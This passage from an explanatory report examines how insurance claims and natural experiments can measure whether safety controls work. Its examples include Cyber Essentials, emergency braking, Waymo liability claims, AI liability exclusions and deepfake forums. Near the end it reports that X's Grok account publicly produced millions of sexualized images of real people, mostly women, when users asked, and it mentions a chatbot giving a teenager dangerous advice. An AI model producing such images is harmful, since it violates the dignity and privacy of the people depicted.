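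A study of a control's effect would also need many firms, because claims are rare. At Coalition's claims rate, the average policyholder makes a claim about once in 65 years. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% reduction in claims, a study would need to follow about 14,000 firms with the control and 14,000 without it for a year. Large insurers have enough customers for this, which is one of the best reasons to use their data.

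#### Checking an outcome the control cannot affect

Researchers can also test for confounding by choosing an outcome that the control should not change. In 2025, 14% of At-Bay's claims began with an attack on a customer's vendor or client. A firm's own login security should do little to prevent these claims. If firms with multifactor authentication also had fewer of them, something else about those firms would be responsible.

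The size of the false effect gives a rough correction for maturity. Suppose firms with a control have 57% fewer break-ins but also 40% fewer claims that begin with a vendor. If maturity affects both equally, it accounts for a fall from 100 break-ins to 60, and the control accounts for the further fall to 43, a reduction of about 28%.

The weakest assumption is that the effects are equal. Mature firms may choose their vendors well, or they may be much better at preventing break-ins than at avoiding other problems. A clean result is also only mildly reassuring, because the chosen outcome may not be sensitive to the differences that matter.

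### The 92% claim for Cyber Essentials

The British government has relied unusually heavily on insurance data to promote Cyber Essentials, its certification scheme for basic security measures. In October 2024 the minister for cybersecurity, Feryal Clark, said the government had always believed in the scheme and could "now prove" that it improves security. Her proof, given in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, was that certified organizations were 92% less likely than others to make an insurance claim.

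Earlier versions of the figure were lower. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body behind the scheme, reported 60% for small and medium-sized businesses in its *Annual Review 2022* and 80% the following year. The 92% comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies certification, according to Anne W's NCSC article *A decade of Cyber Essentials*. None of these statements includes the number of claims or policies, or mentions adjusting for size or sector.

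The 80% figure comes from comparing certified organizations with uncertified ones that had the same insurance policy, according to Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). Using one policy strengthens the comparison because a claim is defined the same way for both groups. But the groups may have obtained the policy in very different ways. Certified organizations with annual turnover below £20 million can opt in to £25,000 of free cover. Uncertified organizations had to get their cover another way, and may have done so because they expected a cyber incident.

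The free policy could also produce few claims for reasons unrelated to security. Some certified organizations told the evaluators that they already had a policy with higher limits. After an attack, they might well claim on that policy instead, and the provider of the free policy would record no claim.

Organizational maturity is another problem. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that fewer than 1% of eligible organizations held a certificate in early 2024. Those that volunteer are probably more careful than the rest, though some certify because a customer requires it. Pye Tait Consulting found that certified organizations thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway, and warned that these organizations might be "more predisposed to being cyber secure". The evaluators could not match similar certified and uncertified organizations within the project's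 constraints.

The effects of these explanations multiply. Suppose that certified organizations would have had 60% fewer incidents even without the scheme, that they are 60% less likely to claim on this policy after an incident, and that the scheme itself halves the number of incidents. Their claims rate would be 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 8% of the other group's, which matches the published reduction of 92%. The scheme's real effect could be larger or smaller than half, and we can't tell which from the published figure.

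The desk study assessed software flaws on paper, not incidents, although its finding that 98.5% of vulnerabilities would be at least partly mitigated seems to agree with the 92%. It rated 69% as fully mitigated and 29% as partly mitigated. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that no vulnerabilities would be mitigated without the controls, but that is a much weaker baseline than real uncertified organizations, which usually have some defenses. In a 2023 government survey, 20% of businesses reported following the scheme's rules in all five technical areas, far more than were certified.

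Clark also stated, without naming a source, that organizations requiring certification from their suppliers have fewer third-party incidents. In the evaluation, published the same day, only 8% of organizations using the scheme to manage supplier risks had noticed a reduction in incidents, while 35% had not and 57% could not tell. These figures are weak evidence either way, because most organizations don't keep the records they would need to notice a change.

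The government knows which organizations are certified, but in *Cybercrime*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister acknowledged that it does not hold data on whether those organizations reported an incident (Narayan, 2025). The same answer cited the 92% figure as grounds for confidence. The government could produce considerably better evidence from information it already has by matching the list of certificates to incident reports and comparing each organization's record before and after certification.

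### Who and what the claims leave out

Even a careful study of claims covers only organizations that wanted insurance and could get it. In a British government survey reported by Assured (2025), 52% of large businesses had some cover for cyber risks, compared with 65% of medium-sized and 62% of small businesses. A large company without insurance may be careless, or it may have good enough security and enough cash not to need a policy.

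Insurers' decisions about whom to accept can also reverse a result. According to Marsh McLennan, businesses that lacked any of 12 key controls were more likely to be refused cover. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented firms and a control that does nothing, an insurer might reject every immature firm without the control. The firms with the control would still have an incident rate of 3.6%, but the only insured firms without it would be the 100 mature ones, whose rate is 2%. The control would then seem to increase incidents by 80%, although it seemed to prevent 57% of them before the insurer rejected any firms.

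Seymour and Woods warned regulators that once insurers discover that a product or practice predicts claims, they avoid customers with that weakness or require them to fix it, so the next study finds a different effect. Widespread adoption also changes the measured effect. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that multifactor authentication had become so common among Marsh McLennan's clients that it no longer distinguished them much.

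Choosing customers well can also make an insurer look better at preventing harm than it is. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, found that the best-performing quarter of cyber insurers paid out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market average. The paper attributes this partly to careful selection and partly to the controls these insurers require and the advice they give. Only the controls and advice prevent harm, because a firm that an insurer rejects can still suffer an attack, with the loss recorded elsewhere or not at all.

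Claims data omit incidents that cost less than the deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays. Suppose a firm has a $25,000 deductible and a control cuts the cost of a typical incident from $40,000 to $20,000. Claims would disappear although the number of incidents stayed the same. A control that prevented only $10,000 incidents would have no visible effect on claims. Claims data can also understate very large losses. At-Bay's biggest claim for lost business in 2025 reached the policy's $5 million limit, and the true cost was probably much higher.

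Misstatements on application forms usually make a good control look weaker than it is. If a control halves risk from 8% to 4%, but 30% of the firms that report having it do not have it, the rate among all firms that report it will be 5.2%, an apparent reduction of 35% instead of 50%. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack, alleging that the company had misrepresented its use of multifactor authentication. The two sides agreed to void the policy. Insurers tend to discover such errors only when they investigate a claim. If researchers corrected only those firms' records, they would move victims into the group without the control, while firms that made the same error but had no incident would stay in the group with it. This would make the control look better than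 it is.

Claims also miss harm to people the policy doesn't cover. This is a modest problem for ransomware, where the main victim is often the policyholder. It would be a serious problem when evaluating many AI safeguards, because a company whose chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice has nothing to claim for unless the family takes legal action.

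## Insurance claims from automated driving and from AI liability

Car insurance covers harm to other people, and almost every American driver has to buy it. Massachusetts made it compulsory in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Insurers know how many cars they cover and for how long. Researchers can usually tell which safety equipment a car has from its exact version or identification number, so they don't have to rely on the owner's account.

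The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) collects claims from insurers that cover 85% of private passenger vehicles in the United States. Its sister organization, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), runs crash tests and studies crash records. Insurers of AI liability have nothing comparable. They rarely know which customers use AI or for what, and many claims that involve AI are filed under another category.

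### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. IIHS (2024) reports that claims for damage to other people's vehicles were 8% lower for 2017–19 Nissan Rogues with emergency braking and a collision warning than for Rogues without them. For 2013–17 BMWs and Minis, the difference was 13%.

These reductions look modest because they cover every kind of crash. The driver-education site MyCarDoesWhat (2016) explains that claims data don't show whether a car ran into the back of another, which is what the brakes are meant to prevent. Police reports do show this, and Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, used reports from 22 states to compare crashes per insured vehicle year. Most comparisons were between cars of the same model with and without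 the optional equipment, but Volvo's low-speed system was standard, so Cicchino compared those Volvos with similar cars from other makers.

| System | Striking a vehicle from behind | Striking a vehicle from behind, with injuries | Being struck from behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning only | 27% lower | 20% lower | 13% lower |
| Low-speed braking without a warning | 43% lower | 45% lower | 12% lower |
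| Warning and braking at higher speeds | 50% lower | 56% lower | 20% higher |

A later analysis found that Rogues with a warning and emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes. That is compatible with the 8% fall in claims. If such crashes make up about a sixth of claims, halving them reduces the total by about 8%. Researchers who had only the total could easily have concluded that the warning and braking had very little effect.

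The last column of the table helps check for confounding. IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016) left cars that were struck from behind out of its main analysis because the equipment wasn't expected to prevent those crashes. Yet cars with only a warning had 13% fewer of them. Perhaps people who pay extra for a warning drive more carefully. If that difference affected both kinds of crash equally, the warning would account for a reduction of about 16%, not 27%. But some of the 13% might be a real benefit of the warning, if it leads drivers to brake earlier and more gently.

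Confounding of that kind can't explain the 50% reduction for the full system, because cars with that system were struck from behind more often. Sudden braking may give the driver behind too little time to react, which would be a form of displacement. If a car was equally likely to strike and be struck, the two effects together would reduce its rear-end crashes by 15%. The increase in being struck should shrink as more of the cars behind get emergency braking too.

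The estimated reduction rose from 39% in the first version of the study to 50% after IIHS added another carmaker's vehicles and more recent crashes from some states. IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* found that, for 2016–20 models, rear-end crashes fell by 53% with other passenger vehicles, 38% with trucks and 41% with motorcycles. The exact figure is uncertain, but repeated studies of different vehicles make it very likely that the brakes prevent many crashes.

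### Partial automation and the headlights

Partial automation keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver watches the road. HLDI (2019) reported early evidence that Nissan's version, ProPILOT Assist, was "preventing crashes and reducing insurance losses", but a 2021 HLDI study found no benefit beyond that of emergency braking.

HLDI's data don't show whether the system was on during a crash or what type of road the car was on, so thousands of low-speed collisions could hide a benefit on highways. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked for such a benefit in police crash reports, and at first seemed to find one. Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, compared with 54% fewer for Rogues with a warning, emergency braking and adaptive cruise control. Rogues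 with both ProPILOT Assist and lane departure prevention had 44% fewer lane departure crashes.

But the apparent benefit was just as large on slower roads, where drivers have little reason to turn the system on. Below 37 mph, its lane-centering feature works only when the car is following another vehicle. Something else about the cars or their drivers was probably responsible.

The difference was greatest in the dark, likely in part because of the headlights. Rogues of that age had poorly rated headlights unless the buyer chose a premium package, and those with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better ones. But IIHS has found that better headlights prevent only about 15% of single-vehicle crashes at night. That is too few to explain a 44% reduction, so the drivers or other equipment probably differed too.

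The BMW data showed no significant effect of partial automation on lane departure crashes. IIHS concluded that there was little evidence of a safety benefit, which does not prove that there is none. The vehicles were five to 11 years old by then, and newer systems may be better.

A chatbot company could test an output filter the same way, by checking whether users with the filter also suffer less harm through features it doesn't cover.

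### From crash studies to a braking rule

In 2016, 20 carmakers agreed with IIHS and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, to make low-speed emergency braking standard by September 2022. About 90% of new light vehicles made in 2022 had some form of it. Congress also ordered NHTSA to make emergency braking compulsory, and the agency issued its rule in 2024. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* cites IIHS's estimate of a 50% reduction in front-to-rear crashes and predicts the rule will save at least 362 lives a year.

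The rule requires much more than the systems in IIHS's early studies could do. Cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a crash with another vehicle is imminent, and detect pedestrians in the dark. Since nearly all new cars already had some emergency braking, most of the rule's benefit must come from better performance. The crash records are strong evidence for emergency braking in general, but the case for this stricter standard depends more on track tests, in which many 2019 and 2020 models repeatedly avoided collisions at speeds above those in NHTSA's existing procedures.

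More recent tests have been less encouraging. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that 2025 models still had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. On November 24, 2026, the agency proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. It also asked for data on unnecessary braking. Despite the title, the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA makes the extension final. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal's official publication.

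Carmakers had sought more than a delay, and their trade association went to court over the rule in January 2025. The case was on hold as of April 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). By contrast, Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the two-year extension unnecessary and dangerous to road users, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026).

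### Waymo's liability claims

Researchers can also use insurance claims to evaluate self-driving cars. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues studied 25.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis and belongs to Google's parent company, worked on the study with Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers.

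They counted liability claims, which other people make when they hold a driver responsible for damage or injury. For comparison, Waymo (2024) says that Swiss Re drew on more than 500,000 claims from over 200 billion miles of human driving. Human Progress quotes the number of claims:

| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | Range compatible with chance |
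| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 78% to 95% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 72% to 99% |

The ranges are 95% intervals that allow for chance in Waymo's small number of claims but treat the human figures as exact. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021, which are more likely to have features such as emergency braking, so newer cars alone don't explain Waymo's advantage.

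#### Are the roads and drivers comparable?

In an earlier study of 3.8 million miles, Swiss Re calculated the human rate from private cars insured in the zip codes where Waymo operated. Waymo had no injury claims and 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 property damage claims for the human drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) warns that the human mileage was an estimate and may be inaccurate. The error would have to be very large to change the conclusion. In the larger study, if people had driven 20% further than estimated, the reduction in property damage claims would be 86% instead of 88%.

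The choice of roads is harder to correct for. People who live in those zip codes also drive elsewhere, including on freeways, which usually have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Including freeway miles could therefore make human drivers look safer. Waymo decides where its cars go and when they stop running, and avoiding difficult streets or bad weather would make its cars look safer.

The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or 17 years old. It is a fair baseline if Waymo's rides replace a cross-section of ordinary trips, but the benefit is probably smaller if they mostly replace rides with sober professional drivers.

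Insurance claims depend on how people and companies respond to crashes, as well as on the crashes themselves. People might be more willing to seek money from a large company than from a neighbor, but Waymo may also be better at disputing weak claims because its cars record their surroundings. Both injury claims were still open when Waymo announced the results.

#### Company authors and newer data

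Engadget's *Waymo's driverless cars are apparently an insurance company's dream* describes the study as an unpaid partnership, but Waymo employees, who had an obvious interest in the result, were among its authors. Measuring outcomes by liability claims offers some protection against bias, because the people who make the claims don't work for Waymo. But nobody outside Waymo and the insurer can repeat the analysis without their data.

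*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), an independent study, compared 2,100 accidents involving automated driving or driver assistance with 35,113 involving human drivers. It found that automated vehicles were less likely to have accidents in most similar situations but more likely in some. The data include only accidents, so they are better for finding situations that automated cars handle badly than for estimating accidents per mile.

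*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025, and passed 200 million in February 2026. If injury claims continued at the same rate, 200 million miles would produce about 16, compared with 206 for human drivers. The confidence interval for the reduction in injury claims would then narrow to between 87% and 96%. The longer distance would also make it possible to learn something about deaths. Americans die in crashes at a little over one per 100 million miles, so the earlier 25.3 million miles were far too few.

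#### A whole system, not one control

Emergency braking is a single feature, so researchers can compare otherwise similar cars with and without it. Waymo's result reflects everything that differs between its service and a private car, including the sensors, the driving software, maintenance, and the choice of where to operate. It is good evidence that replacing human drivers with this service would reduce claims under similar conditions, but it doesn't show how much any one safeguard contributes. To measure that, Waymo would have to compare its own cars with and without the safeguard.

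If customers of one AI company make fewer insurance claims than customers of another, the cause could be the model, the filters, the staff or the kind of customer, so copying one of the filters might not reduce claims at all.

### Few confirmed AI losses and a large grey area

For AI liability, insurers are still trying to work out which claims involve AI. *AI Risk*, published in July 2026 by Allianz, one of the world's largest insurers, says that few losses have been clearly confirmed. It describes a large "grey area" of cyberattacks, business decisions and operational failures in which AI probably played a part but nobody can prove it.

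In November the company's commercial insurance arm followed up with a longer report. According to the press release reprinted in LiveNews.co.nz's *Allianz* (2026), AI would not be among its top 20 causes of loss, although businesses ranked it second in Allianz's annual survey of the risks that worry them. Hinton (2026) reports in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that most insurers aren't yet set up to track claims involving AI. Employees often use AI without approval or documentation, so even the policyholder may not know that it was involved.

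Allianz calls the confirmed losses "the tip of the iceberg". That could well be right, but the company sells insurance against these losses, and nobody has measured the unconfirmed ones. Data are so scarce that in 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in London's Lloyd's market, surveyed its members' opinions instead.

Better labeling would help, but the label "AI claim" covers very different events. Allianz sorts them into four types:

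| Type of loss | Example | Could a filter on the AI's output prevent it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct: the AI causes the harm | Wrong advice that costs a customer money | Possibly |
| Related: AI is a major factor in a wider business or legal problem | Investors sue a company for exaggerating its use of AI | No |
| Accelerated: AI helps someone do harm | A deepfake video call persuades an employee to transfer money | Only a filter on the criminals' AI |
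| Dependency: relying on AI makes another problem worse | An outage disables a retailer's AI forecasting, and its warehouses switch to paper | No |

Investor lawsuits are one of the most visible types of AI claim so far. US investors filed 22 AI-related class actions in the first eight months of 2026, up from 16 in all of 2025. A safeguard could stop a chatbot from ever giving harmful advice without affecting these lawsuits. A study that measured total AI claims might therefore find no effect from the safeguard, just as most of the effect of emergency braking didn't show up in total car claims.

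Allianz makes a claim about one control, the use of AI to prevent and detect attacks. It reports that organizations using AI this way have "materially lower" costs, and that a completed ransomware attack can cost 1,000 times as much as one caught early. The lower costs could reflect better-run companies, as could IBM's figures on security AI. The ransomware figure compares early and late detection, not companies with and without the tools.

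### Hidden coverage and new exclusions

Many AI losses are classified under other labels because the policies that cover them don't mention AI. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports on *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a study led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The study found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in conventional policies never designed for them, including cyber, general liability and professional liability policies. The 90% is a share of what insurers might have to pay, not of claims filed. Critics of the study have pointed out that AIUC, which certifies and insures AI agents, benefits if companies decide they need separate AI insurance.

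Insurers have begun to remove this hidden coverage. Since January 2026, a standard form has let them exclude injury, property damage and advertising harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year. It also cites an April news report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests.

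An excluded loss still hurts someone, but the insurer doesn't pay for it and may never hear about it. Claims could therefore fall sharply without AI becoming any safer. Exclusions can also distort comparisons between companies. Suppose 1,000 firms require a person to approve an AI agent's payments, another 1,000 don't, and approval cuts the yearly risk of a serious loss from 4% to 2%. An insurer covers AI losses at all the firms that require approval but excludes them at three-quarters of the others. The first group makes 20 claims. The second has 40 losses but can claim for only ten, so human approval seems to double the risk. Researchers could correct this by leaving out the firms with exclusions, if they knew which ones had them.

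In the long run, exclusions might improve the data. If companies buy separate AI policies, their claims will already be labeled as AI-related, much as happened with cyber claims when insurers moved cyber risks into separate policies. A few such products exist. CFC added explicit AI coverage to seven product lines in June 2026, and Beazley asks applicants about their AI governance. But CSIS describes this market as small, with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer, so its claims won't represent AI users in general for some time.

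### Will insurers learn which AI controls work?

Advocates of AI insurance expect insurers to act like private regulators. An insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to find out which measures prevent them, and it can then require those measures or charge less to customers who adopt them. CSIS points to the fire safety codes that insurers helped create in the United States, and to the influence of IIHS's crash ratings on car design.

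Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance can also increase harm through moral hazard, because a company that won't have to pay for an accident has less reason to avoid one. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's monitoring and requirements more than offset this effect. Trout, who works for AIUC, thinks this is unlikely to happen by default for developers of the most advanced AI. He proposes requiring them to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialized insurer that they own together.

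Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, are much more doubtful, mainly because of what happened with cyber insurance. Companies kept many attacks secret, and attackers changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future losses. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurers also relied on questionnaires that missed how companies had set up their controls, and competition discouraged them from asking for more intrusive checks.

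Schwarcz and Wolff point out that insurers often supply the lawyers who oversee an investigation after an attack, and that some of those lawyers don't want anyone to write down which safeguards were in place, in case the information comes up in court. An insurer can therefore pay thousands of claims without learning which controls failed. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to become good at limiting their customers' legal liability without making the customers' systems safer. They make an exception for automated cars, whose crashes are frequent and hard to hide.

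Cyber insurers such as Coalition have scanned companies' systems from outside and found weaknesses that predict claims. But these scans can't show whether a company's AI agent needs permission before it moves money, so AI insurers would need access to their customers' internal systems.

Insurers would also need better tests. *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns* (Rosanes, 2026) reports the reinsurance broker's view that standard AI benchmarks measure what models can do, while insurers need to know how and how often models fail. An insurer that can't tell two systems apart will charge both extra for the uncertainty, and the safer company's safeguards won't lower its premium.

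Trout sees the greatest potential in insuring against catastrophes, but insurers can learn the least from claims there because so few catastrophes have occurred. An insurer might still reduce the risk by inspecting developers and paying for safety research, as Trout hopes. But it would have to base its requirements on tests, near misses and expert judgement, which would be no more reliable for an insurer than for anyone else. For common, moderate losses, such as mistaken payments by AI agents, insurers could learn a great deal from claims if they kept the right records.

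### Records that would make AI claims useful

The first requirement is a common code that every insurer would use to record AI's role in a loss, for every type of policy. Allianz is building a framework of this kind, and its four types of loss are a reasonable start. The code should also record whether AI's role is confirmed, suspected, ruled out or unknown. If an insurer marks only confirmed cases, suspected and unknown cases will look like losses without AI.

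Even then, some controls would make AI's role easier to confirm. Suppose detailed logs of what AI agents do help companies catch mistakes early, cutting losses from 40 to 20 a year per 1,000 firms. Investigators can confirm AI's role in 60% of losses at firms with logs, but in only 20% at firms without them. For every 1,000 firms, the insurer will record 12 confirmed AI losses with logs and eight without, so the logs will appear harmful.

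Insurers also need to know which controls each customer had before any loss, including customers who never make a claim. A useful record would come from the system's own settings, not from a yes-or-no question about "human oversight". It would list the model version, the agent's permissions, the actions that need approval, and the date of each change. It should also include a measure of use equivalent to miles driven, such as the number of payments an agent makes. If insurers collected this at the start of a policy, they would have it even if lawyers discouraged record-keeping after an incident.

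One insurer will rarely have enough claims to show whether a control reduces losses. If 1 in 1,000 firms has a confirmed direct AI loss each year, a one-year study would need about 47,000 firms with the control and 47,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that the control halves the risk. Insurers will therefore usually need to pool their claims data, as car insurers do through the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI).

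*Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites as a precedent the Closed Claims Project, in which American anesthesiologists have collected and reviewed settled malpractice claims from many insurers since the 1980s. These claims have helped them recognize common causes of serious injury, but they can't show how often injuries occur because they don't include operations that went well. A pool of AI claims would have the same gap unless insurers also contributed records of customers who had no losses.

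Insurers may not share such records voluntarily, since knowing which customers are risky gives them an advantage over competitors. CSIS proposes creating a federal database of AI incidents and having independent organizations verify companies' controls. Schwarcz and Wolff also want governments to collect the data. They point out that the United States could have required companies to report cyberattacks 20 years earlier if officials hadn't assumed that insurers would gather the information.

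## Natural experiments

Customers choose which controls to adopt, so insurers rarely learn what losses would have been if those customers had chosen differently. In a natural experiment, an outside event, rather than the customer, determines who gets the control and when. For example, a firm that adds a filter because its state requires one is not necessarily better run than a firm in a neighboring state with no such requirement. But the event is seldom as good as random assignment, because legislators and companies often act when harm is already rising.

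### Three designs

#### Interrupted time series

Researchers follow one group over time and look for a break in the trend when the control starts. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 chatbot conversations every week, and the number with harmful answers falls steadily from 118 in week 1 to 100 in week 10. The company then turns on a filter, and in week 15 the reviewers find 75. If the earlier trend had continued, they would have found 90, so the filter's estimated effect is 15 fewer conversations with harmful answers. Comparing week 15 with week 10 would overstate the effect as 25, because the number was already falling before the filter was turned on.

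Comparing harm before and after a control is introduced works only if the earlier trend would have continued without the control and nothing else relevant happened at about the same time. Both assumptions are risky for AI products, which companies update constantly.

#### Difference-in-differences

A second group that the event did not affect can stand in for everything else that changed:

Effect = (A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀)

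A₀ and A₁ are the outcomes for the affected group before and after the event, and B₀ and B₁ are the outcomes for the unaffected group. Suppose a regulator orders one of two equally popular image generators to add a filter, and the number of victims changes like this:

| | Victims a month before | Victims a month after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generator with the new filter | 500 | 400 | −100 |
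| Generator without it | 400 | 360 | −40 |

The estimated effect is −100 − (−40) = −60, or 60 fewer victims a month. Any fixed difference between the two groups, including one in organizational maturity, cancels out, so they don't have to start at the same level. But the estimate is valid only if the groups would have followed parallel trends without the event. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel beforehand, but not whether they would have stayed parallel.

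Displacement invalidates this design because it could produce the same four numbers even if the filter prevented nothing. For example, the number of victims might have fallen by 70 at each generator anyway, while 30 cases a month moved from the first to the second. The formula counts those 30 cases twice, once as a fall at the first generator and once as a rise at the second, and gives a benefit of 60.

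#### Synthetic control

When no single group makes a good comparison, researchers can use a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several unaffected groups that closely matches the affected group before the event. For example, 60% of one forum's weekly post count plus 40% of another's might match a third forum's count for the six months before the event. If the first two forums then have 200 and 300 posts a week, the expected number for the third without the event is 240.

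The weighted average must closely match the affected group before the event, and it must be reasonable to assume that the match would have continued without the event. The event must not affect the comparison groups, and nothing else may disrupt them. To judge whether a gap could be chance, researchers run a placebo test, repeating the calculation for each comparison group as if the event had affected it. If the affected group departs furthest from its expected path among 27 groups, the p-value is 1/27, or 0.037. With ten groups, the p-value can't go below 0.1, however large the effect.

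### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the end of MrDeepfakes

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used synthetic controls to study sexual deepfakes, which are fake explicit images of real people made without their consent. The TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a federal crime in the United States to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated, and requires platforms to remove them on request. The House of Representatives passed the bill on April 28, 2025, making it nearly certain to become law. A week later, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, shut down, saying that a critical service provider had cut it off.

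Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro followed three other forums for 48 weeks, from November 2024 to September 2025. One was 4chan, an anonymous forum with little moderation. They withheld the names of the other two to avoid sending them visitors. On each forum, they compared the subforums devoted to deepfakes with other pornographic subforums. If the law and the closure had suppressed deepfakes, activity in the deepfake subforums should have dropped below the expected level in the 23 weeks after the House vote.

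| Subforum or category | What they counted each week | Average difference from the expected level | Rank in the placebo tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Website A, "Fakes/AI/Deepfakes" | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| Website A, "Fakes/AI/Deepfakes" | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 |
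| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 |
| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |

Only the celebrity category fell, and the drop was small enough to be due to chance. The 4chan board isn't only for deepfakes, but 86.1% of 1,000 sampled opening posts asked for a deepfake. Most of the people pictured were private individuals, whom users often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

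The study is good evidence that the two events did not cause a large, immediate drop in activity on these forums. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also conclude that the events increased activity, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

The closure and the law came a week apart and could have had opposite effects. If the closure sent 1,000 extra posts a week to Website A and the law deterred 263, posts would have risen by the observed 737, and the study could not have detected the law's effect. But MrDeepfakes probably wasn't large enough to supply that many posts. It had 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 134 a week, so most of the growth on Website A must have come from somewhere else.

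Posts on Website A began to rise above the expected level in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote, which is too early for the vote to have caused the first part of the increase. March 16 was a deadline for platforms under Britain's Online Safety Act, and users may also have anticipated the American law. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro repeated the analysis with March 16 as the starting date and found a similar gap (763 posts a week). The increase therefore doesn't depend on the date they chose, but this check can't identify its cause. An incident took 4chan offline from April 14 to April 25, so the weeks just before the vote are a poor guide to what would have happened there without it.

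Better AI tools are another plausible cause. In August 2025, for example, xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to its Grok image generator. Better tools would increase posts in deepfake subforums and have little effect on the others, which matches the pattern in the table. Website B had also only recently introduced its "AI-generated" tag, so some of the growth there may come from users learning to apply it.

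The Act may also have affected the comparison subforums, because it covers real images as well as deepfakes. If it discouraged people from posting leaked photographs there, the deepfake subforums would look busier by comparison.

The study also ended before the part of the law most likely to help victims took effect. Platforms had until May 19, 2026 to set up a process for removing images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces that duty, then sent warning letters to a dozen websites (Newsroom America, 2026). Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign of removals during their study, so their results reflect the criminal ban and the expectation of enforcement. A second study could use the 2026 deadline to compare forums that honor removal requests with forums that ignore them, as Website A appears to do. On 4chan, posts disappear within days anyway,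 so a 48-hour rule may change little.

Two earlier American laws against online sex trafficking had a similar result. In 2018, two large sex advertising sites closed soon after Congress passed the laws. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a study that found that advertisements and visitors at sites outside US jurisdiction increased significantly within months. The study found no apparent effect on violence against women.

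### Grok's image limits

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking the Grok account to undress people in photographs. The account posted the results publicly, often in reply to the person's own picture. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million were sexualized images of women.

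X responded around January 8 by limiting image generation through the account to paying users. On January 14, according to DW, it announced technical measures to stop the account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

The nonprofit AI Forensics sampled 20,000 of Grok's images from the week of December 25 and found that 53% showed people in minimal attire. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share was below 10% on January 13 and 14. Something clearly changed on X, but the comparison can't show how much of the fall was due to a safeguard, or which one.

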